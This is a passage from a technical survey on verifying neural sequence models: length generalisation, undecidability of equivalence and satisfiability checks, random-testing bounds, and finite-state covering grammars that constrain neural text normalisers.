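A transformer can also learn a shortcut, a method that works at the lengths in its training data but fails on longer inputs. Recent work uses C-RASP, another relative of RASP, to predict when this will happen. In C-RASP, each position can count the earlier positions that have some property and compare the counts. To check brackets of a single kind, for example, a program counts the opening and closing brackets and verifies that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals match at the end.

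*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) proves that an algorithm can decide whether C-RASP can express a given regular language, in time polynomial in the number of different effects that input strings can have on the automaton's states. Someone with a finite-state specification can therefore estimate in advance whether a transformer is likely to learn a version that also works on long inputs.

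Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on 125 regular languages. For each one, they trained transformers to output the automaton's state after each symbol, using strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed close to perfect on languages in C-RASP but fell quickly beyond the training lengths on the others. These are best-case results, since they tried many network sizes, discarded runs that made any mistake on test strings of the training lengths, and plotted the best remaining run.

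Parity is outside C-RASP, and so is the flip-flop, a two-state machine that stores the more recent of two settings. A text normaliser would need a flip-flop to keep track of whether the last language tag was English or French. Unique-hard attention could find the last tag in one step. Standard attention also gives some weight to every other position, and over a long enough text their combined weight can exceed the weight on the tag.

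Altabaa and colleagues tested length generalisation on 16 tasks with 27 combinations of network size and position encoding. C-RASP correctly predicted the results for 13 of the tasks, more than any of the six other theories. Two of its three mistakes were on brackets with limited nesting, which C-RASP can express but none of the networks handled reliably at longer lengths. A transformer may therefore fail on long inputs even when C-RASP predicts that it will succeed.

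*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that making transformers larger without adding layers helped little on longer state-tracking problems. Adding recurrence considerably extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but accuracy was still close to chance on much longer sequences. *Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026) instead adds a weighted automaton to the transformer, which lets it express every regular language.

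### What training finds when the function is known

Wang (2023), in *Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models*, trained recurrent encoder-decoders on four string functions whose place in the hierarchy is known: copying a string, reversing it, writing it twice, and writing it as many times as it has letters. The training set had 1,000 random sequences of the 26 letters for each length from 6 to 15. Wang then tested the networks on 5,000 new strings of each length from 1 to 30, including lengths shorter and longer than any in the training set.

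The table shows the percentage of the LSTM's outputs that were entirely correct in its best of three runs. Attention lets the decoder use every hidden state of the encoder instead of only the last one.

| Function | Class | With attention, familiar lengths | With attention, new lengths | Without attention, familiar lengths | Without attention, new lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | sequential | 100.00 | 36.37 | 77.57 | 10.01 |
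| Reverse | regular | 99.88 | 25.79 | 92.85 | 12.42 |
| Write twice | regular | 99.64 | 20.31 | 55.17 | 6.18 |
| Write n times | polyregular | 73.89 | 6.07 | 38.03 | 0.18 |

A network with attention appears to have learned the first three functions when tested on lengths seen in training, but it fails on most strings of new lengths. In preliminary experiments, Wang trained networks on strings of lengths 11 to 30 and 41 to 60. The networks could copy and reverse strings of lengths 31 to 40, but not strings longer than 60. A test set with the same range of lengths as the training data would not have exposed this failure.

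The order of difficulty also differs from the hierarchy. Without attention, the networks learned to reverse a string more easily than to copy it. Wang's explanation is that the first letter of a reversed string is the last one the encoder read, so the network can start by learning short-distance links. In a copy, every letter is equally far from its source.

The network's design matters more here than its size. A recurrent network that writes each letter as soon as it reads it, as a transducer does, learned to copy strings of 10,000 letters with a few hundred parameters, compared with millions in the encoder-decoders.

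Even a network that can copy in principle is more likely to make a mistake as the output gets longer. Wang notes that if each output symbol is wrong with probability ε, the chance that all n symbols are correct is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, a network would copy 1,000 letters perfectly about 37% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a chain of thought if the model never corrects a wrong step.

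Copying matters for text normalisation because most of the text should stay unchanged. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested how well pretrained language models copy. C-RASP with position information can express copying if every token (a word or part of a word) occurs only once, but not if tokens repeat. A transformer can copy by finding the earlier occurrence of the token it has just written and writing the token that followed it. If that token occurs several times, followed by different tokens, this method doesn't determine which of them to write.

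The larger models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families copied strings of up to 50 characters almost perfectly, even with repeats. But they made mistakes on paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled Latin filler text, and most of the mistakes began at a token with more than one possible successor. They copied passages from recent scientific papers without error. Meaningful text gives a model more clues about what comes next, so a test on ordinary prose could miss errors that would appear in part numbers, codes or tables.

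## Which checks are lost when the component is a neural network?

A neural network has no list of states short enough to search, so an auditor needs another method for each of the exact checks. For several of these checks, theorists have proved that no method works for every network.

### Whether a forbidden output is possible

The currency audit proved that no input containing "£" could produce "euros", because no accepting path allowed it. A typical network fails the same audit before anybody looks at its parameters. It gives each possible next symbol a score and turns the scores s₁, …, sₖ into probabilities with the softmax function, so symbol i has the probability

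e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₖ)).

The exponential of a score is never zero, so the network gives every string some probability, as Chen and colleagues point out. If "pounds" scores 10 and "euros" scores −10, "euros" still has a probability of about two in a billion. Rounding can turn a very small probability into zero, but nobody chooses which strings this affects.

The question becomes useful again once a decoding procedure selects one output for each input, because we can then ask whether any input makes it select "euros". Theorists usually study the simpler problem of whether a transformer that only accepts or rejects strings accepts any string at all. Checking whether a transformer ever writes "euros" is at least as hard, because it could write "euros" for the strings that another transformer accepts and "pounds" for the rest.

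In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove that no algorithm can solve even the simpler problem for every transformer encoder with average-hard attention. Their proof uses a puzzle in which tiles must form a triangle, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. The first and last tiles are given, and rules limit which tiles may stand next to or below each other. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether such a triangle is possible.

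A string can list the tiles row by row. The transformer computes each tile's row and column from its position in the string. One attention head attends to the next tile in the row, and another attends to the tile below, which for a tile in the third row is three positions further on. The transformer accepts only correct triangles, so it accepts some string exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The proof holds for numbers of unlimited precision, and also when the number of bits used for each number grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

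That proof does not cover softmax attention. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for softmax transformers with only two attention layers and no information about positions. Such a transformer can check whether the numbers of different letters in a string satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, it can accept the strings with x a's and y b's where x² = 2y² + 1, such as "aaabb". No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, so none can decide whether an arbitrary transformer of this kind accepts at least one string. This proof also relies on precision that can grow with the input.

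### Whether two models are equivalent

An algorithm can exactly compare any two weighted automata with rational weights, but Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for every pair of recurrent language models. Their proof is for single-layer networks with softmax outputs, rational parameters of unlimited precision, and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

The proof starts from Siegelmann and Sontag's network, which simulates a Turing machine. Suppose the network can write only the letter "a" or an end marker, and simulates one step of the machine each time it writes a letter. It always gives "a" a score of 0, and it gives the end marker a score of 1 at the step when the machine halts and 0 at every other step. Both symbols therefore have probability 1/2 at every step except the halting step, where the end marker's probability is e/(1 + e), or about 0.73.

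A second network does not depend on the Turing machine and always gives both symbols probability 1/2, so a string of n a's has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The two networks are equivalent exactly when the machine never halts. If the signal appears after three letters, for example, the first network gives "aaa" a probability of 0.091, while the second gives it 0.0625. An algorithm that could decide whether any two such networks are equivalent would therefore solve the halting problem.

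The difference can be too small for any user to notice. If the machine halts after a million steps, the networks first differ on a string of a million letters, and each network gives all strings of at least that length a total probability of 1/2^1,000,000. The theorem rules out a general test for exact equivalence, but an auditor may need only approximate agreement.

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) extends the negative result from two networks to a network and a weighted automaton. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary ReLU recurrent language model is equivalent to a given weighted automaton, even when the automaton has one state and gives every string of n a's the probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. No algorithm can compute a distance between them either, because a distance is zero exactly when the models are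 equivalent.

They also prove that approximate agreement can be checked if both models are consistent, meaning that the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1. An algorithm can then decide whether any string's probabilities in the two models differ by more than a given c. It lists strings and compares their probabilities until the listed strings have a total probability of more than 1 − c in each model. Each remaining string has a probability below c in both models, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c.

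With c = 0.01, the algorithm can settle the halting example quickly. The seven strings from the empty string to "aaaaaa" have a total probability of 0.992 in the second network. If the first network gives them the same probabilities, the algorithm can stop without finding out whether the Turing machine ever halts.

This works for any computable activation function, but it can be slow. For strings up to a maximum length, deciding whether the largest difference exceeds c is NP-hard, even for a network that needs only two bits per number. Checking exact equivalence on these strings is harder still for ReLU networks with unlimited precision, and can take exponential time.

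These theorems concern language models, which assign probabilities to single strings. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) leaves networks that map one string to another for future research. The negative results still apply to any class of such networks that includes some that ignore their input, because a network that ignores its input is a language model.

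### Whether the probabilities add up to 1

A probabilistic finite-state machine is consistent if it eventually stops with probability 1. This is easy to check, since a machine is consistent if it can reach a stopping point from every state it can enter. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide consistency for every ReLU recurrent language model.

Their example again runs a Turing machine inside the network. Until the machine halts, the probability of the end marker falls at each step, from 0.119 before the first letter to 0.018 before the second and 0.0025 before the third. If the machine never halts, all finite strings together have a probability of about 0.14, and the other 0.86 belongs to text that never ends. If the machine halts, the end marker becomes more likely again and the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1.

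A network can be inconsistent even when training has converged, meaning that the gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues construct a two-layer example, though it is contrived, with "a" as the only training string.

Chain of thought makes termination harder to guarantee. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that idealised softmax transformers can simulate any Turing machine if they can write intermediate steps. So no algorithm can decide in general whether such a transformer will finish its reasoning. A maximum output length forces every run to end, but it may cut off important text, such as "pounds" at the end of an amount.

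### Whether decoding finds the most probable output

In Chen and colleagues' example, some string has a probability of at least 0.25 if the Turing machine halts, and no string has a probability above 0.12 if it never halts. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts, no algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent language model gives some string more than a stated probability.

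For a consistent model, a program can find the most probable string by listing strings until the remaining probability is too small to include a better one. This search always finishes, but Chen and colleagues prove that no computable formula can bound the length of the most probable string based on the network's size, so nobody can calculate from that size how long the search might take. If the string's length is at most a fixed polynomial in the network's size, the problem is NP-complete.

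Practical systems therefore use approximate methods. Greedy decoding writes the most probable symbol at each step, while beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable unfinished outputs and discards the rest. Neither is guaranteed to find the most probable output. Suppose a model gives "a" probability 0.6 and the end marker probability 0.4 at every step. The most probable output is the empty string, with probability 0.4, followed by "a" with 0.24. Greedy decoding chooses "a" every time and never stops, even though the model is consistent. If we instead draw each symbol at random according to these probabilities, the output has 1.5 letters on average.

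A finite-state machine could have these same weights, but a shortest-path algorithm would find its best path and prove it optimal. Beam search can sometimes prove its output optimal too, because adding symbols never makes an output more probable. If every discarded beginning is less probable than the best finished output, that output is optimal. This rarely helps with long outputs. If each of 50 symbols has a probability of 0.9, the whole output has a probability of only about 0.005, so a discarded beginning with a probability of 0.05 could still lead to a more probable output.

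In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne searched exhaustively for the most probable translations in a transformer trained to translate English into German. For more than half of the test sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. Beam search usually failed to find the most probable translation, even when it kept 100 candidates. If each word of a correct 30-word translation has a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.001, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.002 would rank above it. Later models may behave differently, but the result shows that better search can make the output worse, so an audit has to cover the decoding procedure that people will actually use.

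### Whether two components can be checked as one

Composition turns two transducers into a single finite machine that we can search. We can easily run two networks in sequence, but no general construction combines them into such a machine. If a normaliser feeds a pronunciation model, the second network's prediction may depend on every symbol of the normalised text, so there may be no small set of states to pair. We can still bound the probability of a pronunciation for one input. If we list normalised strings with a total probability of 0.98 and add up their contributions, the pronunciation's true probability is at most 0.02 above the sum.

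Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that, even when a simple acceptor describes the forbidden strings, no algorithm can always determine whether a recurrent language model gives any of them at least a certain probability. If the acceptor accepts every string, this is essentially the question about the most probable string.

### Does finite precision bring the checks back?

Deployed networks use numbers of fixed size and limit the length of their inputs, so each has finitely many possible inputs. With a fixed decoding procedure and an output limit, a program could in principle test them all. The questions above are therefore all decidable for such a network, though the checks may still be impractical.

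A recurrent network with fixed precision is a finite-state machine, but usually one with far too many states to list. A transformer can also be much smaller than the finite-state machine that does the same job. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, give an example in which the only acceptable strings count upwards in binary:

0000a₁#0001a₂#0010a₃# … #1111a₁₆#

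Each aᵢ is one of three letters, with rules about which letters may follow each other. At each "#", the transformer attends to the previous "#" to check that the four-digit binary number has increased by 1. The shortest acceptable string has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. Each extra digit requires only a modest addition to the transformer, but with 30 digits the shortest acceptable string would have about 34 billion symbols.

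Bergsträßer and colleagues arrange such counts in rows and also check the columns. This lets them construct transformers of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸. They prove that deciding whether a transformer with unique-hard attention accepts any string is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the transformer's size. Deciding whether two such transformers are equivalent is just as hard. Both results hold even with fixed precision.

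The table compares results on whether a model accepts at least one input. It includes results for state-space models, a newer kind of recurrent model, from *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025). NEXPTIME-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time.

| Model | Restriction | Does it accept any input? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder with average-hard attention | none | no algorithm |
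| Encoder with average-hard attention | maximum input length n | NP-complete if we measure running time against n, NEXPTIME-complete if we measure it against the number of digits in n |
| Encoder with two softmax layers | none | no algorithm |
| Encoder with arbitrary position encodings | fixed precision | decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Transformer with unique-hard attention and masking | none, or fixed precision | EXPSPACE-complete |
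| State-space model | none | no algorithm |
| State-space model | maximum input length n | NP-complete if we measure running time against n |
| State-space model | fixed precision | PSPACE-complete or in EXPSPACE, depending on how we write the number of bits |

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine if its context window is long enough. Fixed precision therefore doesn't make every question decidable for a transformer that reads its own output. An auditor also needs to limit the length of the text, and the time a check takes then depends on how many texts that limit allows.

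Testing every input is practical for amounts from £0.00 to £9,999.99, because there are only a million. At 1,000 inputs a second, the test takes about 17 minutes, and a trusted grammar can supply the correct readings. If every output matches, the network is right on all million amounts. This holds only for the tested software and hardware, because other systems may add rounded numbers in a different order, which can change the output.

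The test becomes impossible if the network also reads three words of context on either side, as Sproat and Jaitly's does. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each amount has 10²⁴ possible contexts, so there are 10³⁰ inputs. At a million inputs a second, testing them all would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ years.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that sees only inputs and outputs may have to test every input, since the last one could be the only failure. A verifier that examines the parameters might rule out many inputs at once, but *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports that researchers have done little work on verifying transformers.

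Verification is more manageable for small, carefully chosen tasks. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified parts of a transformer with about 8,000 parameters that choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket. Each task had only 128 inputs, so checking the choice for every input was feasible. A solver also proved that no sufficiently small change to the numbers just before the output could alter a choice. Enumeration can't prove this because there are infinitely many such changes.

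Somani then verified a quotation-mark circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 on 1,280 prompts, in 67 seconds. To make this possible, Somani removed the model's normalisation layers and replaced some of its attention heads with short programs. The proof applies only to the modified circuit, with exact arithmetic, on those prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside that set.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) verifies C-RASP programs, which resemble transformers. It translates them into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems that already has good verification tools. These tools can check whether a program accepts at least one input and whether two programs are equivalent. No algorithm can answer these questions for every C-RASP program, but finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds for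 each benchmark. The method doesn't verify an ordinary trained transformer, because nobody has a general way to translate one into C-RASP.

These successes are compatible with the impossibility results, which only rule out an algorithm that works for every network in a class. A particular network may be much easier to check than those constructed in the proofs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes relating such worst-case results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

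### What random tests can establish

When proof is impractical, an auditor can test a random sample of inputs. Suppose the network fails with probability p on an input drawn from some distribution. The probability that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

If the failure rate p is at least ln(1/δ)/n, the probability that all n tests pass is at most δ. So if all n tests pass, we can say with confidence 1 − δ that p is below ln(1/δ)/n. For n = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.996/3,000, or about 0.1%. If one test fails, the 95% bound rises to about 0.16%. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, we would need about three million tests without a failure.

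The number of tests doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, which is an advantage over enumeration. But the bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Only about 0.15% of the tokens in Sproat and Jaitly's English test set were measurements, so a random sample of 3,000 tokens from it would contain only four or five. Even if the network passed every test, the bound would still allow it to misread about 65% of measurements. To get the same bound for measurements alone, an auditor would need to sample 3,000 of them separately.

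The bound can still be useful if the distribution changes by a known amount. If no input is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the tests, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 1%. This limit does not apply when somebody deliberately searches for inputs that fail. The auditor also needs a new sample after the network is retrained, because the old tests may have influenced the new version.

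Sampling can also replace an exact equivalence check. Agarwal and colleagues propose a test that uses samples of a model's output to judge whether its distribution is close to that of a weighted automaton. The distance between the two is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all strings. If this distance is at most ε, the model and the automaton give any set of outputs probabilities that differ by at most ε/2. So if the distance is at most 0.01 and the automaton never produces a forbidden output, the model produces one at most 0.5% of the time.

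We can add the error bounds of two networks in sequence only if we test the second network on outputs from the first. If each passes all 3,000 of its tests, we can be at least 90% confident that the pair fails less than 0.2% of the time. Testing the pair as a whole on 3,000 inputs takes half as many tests and, if it passes them all, gives 95% confidence that it fails less than 0.1% of the time.

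## What errors do networks make that a transducer would rule out, and do finite-state filters stop them?

Engineers have compared neural networks with finite-state grammars on text normalisation since 2016, so the task shows how much the missing checks matter in practice. The networks soon matched the grammars on overall accuracy, but they also made errors that a well-written grammar would rule out, such as reading a pound sign as "euros".

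### Fluent readings with the wrong meaning

A network can learn to normalise text only from written expressions paired with their spoken forms. People rarely produce such pairs, because English speakers don't need help to read "6ft". Sproat and Jaitly therefore generated them by running 1.1 billion words of English Wikipedia and 290 million words of Russian through Kestrel, Google's rule-based normaliser. *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications* (Zhang, Sproat and colleagues, 2019) describes Kestrel's two stages. One set of grammars sorts each expression into a class, such as date or money, and records its parts, so "$30" becomes a currency and an amount. A second set turns that record into words. Kestrel's readings were wrong about 0.1% of the time in English and 2.1% in Russian, so the networks learned from some incorrect examples.

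Sproat and Jaitly's first system had two LSTMs. One generated possible readings for each expression, and the other, a language model, selected among them using the surrounding words. The best version got 99.3% of English tokens right. Their second system, a single network with attention, got 99.7% right. The table shows some of the mistakes, with the Russian example in translation.

| Input | Correct reading | Network's reading | System |
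|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | sixty | six | two LSTMs |
| £900 million | nine hundred million pounds | nine hundred million euros | two LSTMs |
| 16 GB (Russian) | sixteen gigabytes | sixteen hours | two LSTMs |
| 55th | fifty fifth | five fifth | attention |
| 11/10/2008 | 10 November 2008, in words | 10 October 2008, in words | attention |
| 18:00:00Z | a time of day, beginning "eighteen hours" | eighteen hundred cubic minutes | attention |

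Most of these errors are unrecoverable, because the readings sound natural and a listener who can't see the text can't tell what it said. Sproat and Jaitly attribute the wrong units to networks being good at grouping words that occur in similar contexts. "Seconds" and "kilograms" both follow numbers, so a network may swap one for the other. A language model can't correct the error, because "twenty seconds" and "twenty kilograms" may fit the sentence equally well.

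The test also made the networks look better than they were, because about 99.5% of the English test tokens had appeared in the training data. The attention model got 99.8% of those tokens right, but only 90.6% of the tokens it had never seen.

### A grammar that limits the network's choices

Sproat and Jaitly's remedy was a covering grammar, a transducer that allows every acceptable reading of an expression and some unacceptable ones. The network chooses among them, so a covering grammar can be much simpler than Kestrel. Theirs had about 150 lines and covered only measurements and money. It used a list of about 450 units and currencies, plus a transducer for number names that was learned automatically from a few hundred examples.

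For an input such as "2kg", the filter works as follows:

1. The program composes the input with the grammar. If the grammar doesn't match the input, the network decodes alone.
2. If it does match, the program erases the input labels, which leaves an acceptor for the allowed readings, "two kilogram" and "two kilograms".
3. The program makes every state of this acceptor final, so that the network may also stop partway, at "two". Stopping early costs nothing, but stopping at the end of a complete reading has a cost of −1000, which is a large reward.
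4. Each time the network is about to write a word, the program looks up the cost of every possible next word. A word that leads outside the acceptor has infinite cost. The program adds these costs to the network's own scores.

Suppose the network reads "£5" as "five" with probability 0.99 and as "five pounds" with probability 0.001. Their negative logarithms, used as weights, are 0.01 and 6.9. The reading with the lower weight is chosen, so the network alone would output "five". The reward lowers the weight of "five pounds" to about −993, so that reading is chosen instead. The network actually made this error, and the filter corrected it, along with "thirty two revolutions per minute" for "33 rpm" and "eleven billion danish" for an amount in dirhams.

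For these experiments, Sproat and Jaitly trained the network on only about 11 million tokens per language, roughly what a small team could label by hand in a few weeks. They then picked out sentences with many measurements and amounts of money.

| Test expressions | Number | Network alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| English measurements | 979 | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| English money | 312 | 96.5% | 97.1% |
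| English measurements absent from training | about 864 | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| English money absent from training | 471 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Russian measurements absent from training | about 1,132 | 87.7% | 85.6% |
| Russian money absent from training | about 156 | 83.2% | 79.6% |

The filter cut the errors on the 979 English measurements from about 21 to 9. Most of its apparent harm in Russian comes from the answer key. In 34 of the 50 cases where the filter scored worse, Kestrel had wrongly labelled a well-formed expression as silence. In nearly all the others, the Wikipedia contributor had used the wrong grammatical form. Kestrel had corrected the grammar and the network had learned to do the same, while the filter made the system read what was written. Sproat and Jaitly also counted 67 Russian cases where the filtered reading was plainly better, such as "10 kN" (ten kilonewtons), which the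 network alone had read as "ten kilolitres".

### Where the filter lets errors through

The filter does nothing when the grammar fails to match the input. It missed "600 billion kWh" because the measurement rules didn't allow for a word like "billion", and it also missed "7000 hg" and "30'" (thirty feet). It failed to match most of the misread amounts of money that were absent from training, so the score there didn't change. This is a weakness because unusual inputs are likely to be missing from both the grammar and the network's training data.

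Even when the grammar matches, the network may stop partway through a permitted reading, such as at "two hundred" for "200 kg". The reward makes this unlikely, but it can't help if the search has already discarded the complete reading. The grammar also allows some wrong readings, so "1 g" still came out as "one grams", though no listener would misunderstand that. In three cases involving Indian rupees, the grammar matched but the output was wrong. "Rs.149" came out as "six", which isn't the beginning of a correct reading. Sproat and Jaitly think the network probably never proposed the right answer, and they suggest overriding it in such cases.

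The filter as built therefore strongly influences the network but does not guarantee correct output. An auditor can at least find the gaps in the grammar without running the network. Erasing the grammar's output labels leaves an acceptor for the inputs the grammar matches, and the complement of that acceptor accepts every input the grammar misses. Intersecting the complement with a pattern for measurements (a number, an optional word like "billion", then a unit) would have shown that the grammar misses "600 billion kWh" before any test did.

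### Covering grammars learned from data

Writing a covering grammar for each language takes work, so Zhang and colleagues developed a way to learn most of it from examples. For number names, the method needs the meanings of the basic words and about 300 longer examples. The French for 97 is "quatre-vingt-dix-sept", or "four twenty ten seven". One transducer lists ways to build 97 from smaller numbers:

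- 90 + 7
- 80 + 10 + 7
- 4 × 20 + 10 + 7.

Another lists ways to combine the four words, in order, by adding and multiplying:

- 4 + 20 + 10 × 7
- 4 + 20 + 10 + 7
- 4 × 20 + 10 + 7.

Only the last expression is on both lists, so the French name must be built that way. Both lists are finite-state, so a program can find the match by intersecting two acceptors. It uses a few hundred such matches to build a grammar that can name numbers not among those examples.

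For dates, the program lines up each written date with its spoken form and replaces the month, day and year with slots. "January the fourth nineteen ninety nine" then yields a pattern that also fits "March the fifth twenty twelve". The program keeps only patterns that occur at least 50 times, to avoid learning accidental ones.

Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in how the first filter combined its scores with the network's. Suppose the network gives "one two three" and "one twenty three" a probability of 0.4 each as readings of "123", then gives the end marker a probability of 0.5 after the first and 0.9 after the second. The complete readings have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.36, so "one twenty three" should be chosen. But if the program removes forbidden words before it turns scores into probabilities, only the end marker remains after either reading, so its probability rises to 1 and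 the two readings tie. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute the probabilities first and remove the forbidden words afterwards.

Their largest test used about a million tokens for each language, collected for a public Kaggle competition. The table counts English errors, leaving out cases where the network gave the same output with and without the grammar.

| Class | Network alone | With covering grammar |
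|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 453 | 75 |
| Cardinal numbers | 49 | 15 |
| Dates | 24 | 4 |
| Money | 18 | 4 |

The network did so badly on measurements because Google had changed how Kestrel splits text into tokens. An expression like "5 kilograms" had been two tokens in the training data and was now one, and the network read "45 minutes" as "forty five millimeters". Accuracy on measurements was 73.3% without the grammar and 88.5% with it. Most of the 75 remaining errors were harmless, such as "forty five minute". Only one was unrecoverable, where the system read "4 kg" as "four grams". Zhang and colleagues attribute that error to the grammar, because the method used to learn it had evidently picked up a wrong rule.

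A learned grammar can also forbid a correct reading. In a separate sample of about 10 million English tokens, the grammar matched about 500,000 and allowed Kestrel's reading, the reference answer, for about 99% of them. The filter would have ruled out that answer for the other 5,000 or so.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the system on 540,000 hand-checked tokens. Adding the grammar removed 80 errors, all of them unrecoverable, such as reading "€90 million" as "ninety million dollars". After they excluded acceptable variants and annotators' mistakes, 1,536 real errors remained, or 0.28% of tokens. They estimated that Kestrel, the rule-based system that had labelled the neural system's original training data, made about 3,600 errors, more than twice as many.

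But its remaining errors included reading the Roman numeral "II" as "the third" and, in rare cases, the word "but" as "Sunday". According to Zhang and colleagues, Kestrel never makes errors of this sort. Other network designs still made them. A transformer they trained on whole sentences, as if normalisation were translation, read "Yahoo!" as "o m l".

### Letting the grammar propose and the network choose

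A hybrid system can also use the transducer to generate the possible readings and the network only to rank them. *Shallow Fusion of Weighted Finite-State Transducer and Language Model for Text Normalization* (Bakhturina, Zhang and Ginsburg, 2022) describes such a system, built at Nvidia. For "The train leaves on 1/4", the transducer produces "January fourth", "one quarter" and "one divided by four", and a pretrained language model selects the one that best fits the sentence.

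The weights ensure that only finished readings reach the language model. Each expression that the transducer fully normalises adds between 1 and 1.01 to an output's total weight, while leaving a word unchanged adds 100 and leaving a punctuation mark unchanged adds 2. The program keeps every output whose total is within 0.2 of the lowest. If a sentence has at most 20 expressions, the totals of fully normalised outputs differ by at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, so the program keeps them all. A half-finished reading such as "one/four" has a total above this limit, so the program discards it.

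In this design the network only chooses among readings the transducer allows, so it can't add one of its own. If the transducer has no path from "£" to "euros", the system can't say "euros" for "£", whatever probability the language model gives it. The system can still choose the wrong reading, and it sometimes read "Henry III" as "Henry three".

Bakhturina and colleagues compared their system with a purely neural one called Duplex and with a transducer that ignores context. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system got entirely right.

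| Test set | Sentences | Transducer alone | Duplex | Transducer and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Wikipedia data | 7,551 | 97.29 | 99.07 | 97.79 |
| Audiobook text (LibriTTS) | 7,677 | 98.65 | 90.40 | 99.01 |
| Ambiguous expressions | 231 | 68.83 | 55.41 | 94.37 |

Duplex performed better only on the kind of data it was trained on, 800,000 sentences of Google's Wikipedia text with Kestrel's labels. On audiobook text it made nearly ten times as many errors as the hybrid. It also read "10001" as "one hundred thousand one" and left out a digit when reading a postcode. The transducer typically failed on unfamiliar formats. For example, it read "75F" as "seventy five F" instead of "seventy five degrees Fahrenheit", but most listeners would still understand it.

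The last row is weaker evidence because Bakhturina and colleagues chose those 231 sentences to illustrate ambiguity. The sentences do show why they wanted a language model. "1/4" can be a date or a fraction, and a grammar given only the expression cannot determine which is meant.

### How common are unrecoverable errors?

In *Boring Problems Are Sometimes the Most Interesting*, Sproat (2022) issued a public challenge to build a purely neural normaliser that makes no unrecoverable errors, ideally for a language as complex as Russian. Sproat thought more training data would not be enough, because networks that had seen thousands of number names had still learned only an approximation of the rule. Rare errors are in one respect worse than common ones, because nobody knows when to expect them. Sproat conceded that finite-state constraints hadn't completely eliminated unrecoverable errors either,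 and expected neural methods to succeed eventually.

*A Chat About Boring Problems*, published the following year, replied that people had exaggerated the danger. The researchers gave GPT-4 a prompt with 28 example sentences, asked for 20 answers to each test sentence and took the most common one. GPT-4's answers differed from Kestrel's on 540 of the 7,551 sentences in Google's test set. After checking these by hand, the researchers counted 108 errors by GPT-4 and 174 by Kestrel. They would have missed any mistake that both systems made in the same way.

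GPT-4 therefore made 38% fewer errors than Kestrel, and more than half of them were merely unnatural. But nine were unrecoverable, against Kestrel's one. The researchers point out that nine is only about 0.1% of the sentences and that a listener could partly work out some of the originals, as when GPT-4 read "1893 - 94" as "eighteen ninety three ninety fourths". But a listener couldn't do this with the catalogue number "004913", which GPT-4 read as "four zero four nine one three". Kestrel's one unrecoverable error, reading "9/11" as "nine elevenths", seems easier to work out.

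The two sides mostly disagree about which number matters. An audiobook publisher might prefer the system with 108 errors. At a million such sentences a day, though, GPT-4 would make about 1,200 unrecoverable errors and Kestrel about 130, so a bank or a hospital might prefer Kestrel's rules. These rates are rough because they are based on only ten unrecoverable errors in all. Even *A Chat About Boring Problems* recommends adding a few finite-state constraints to remove the remaining ones.

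### Six invented number systems

Tests in English can't show whether a model has learned a rule or has seen the answers before. In *Boring Problems Revisited*, Li and Sproat (2026) avoided this problem by inventing six languages whose number names no model could have seen. The simplest has words only for 1 to 9, 10, 100 and 1,000, and combines them regularly. Others add irregular words for the teens and tens, put the units before the tens as German does, or change a word's sound depending on its neighbour. In two of the languages, 1,000 is "one thousand" but 2,000 is "thousand two", a pattern taken from Igbo, a West African language.

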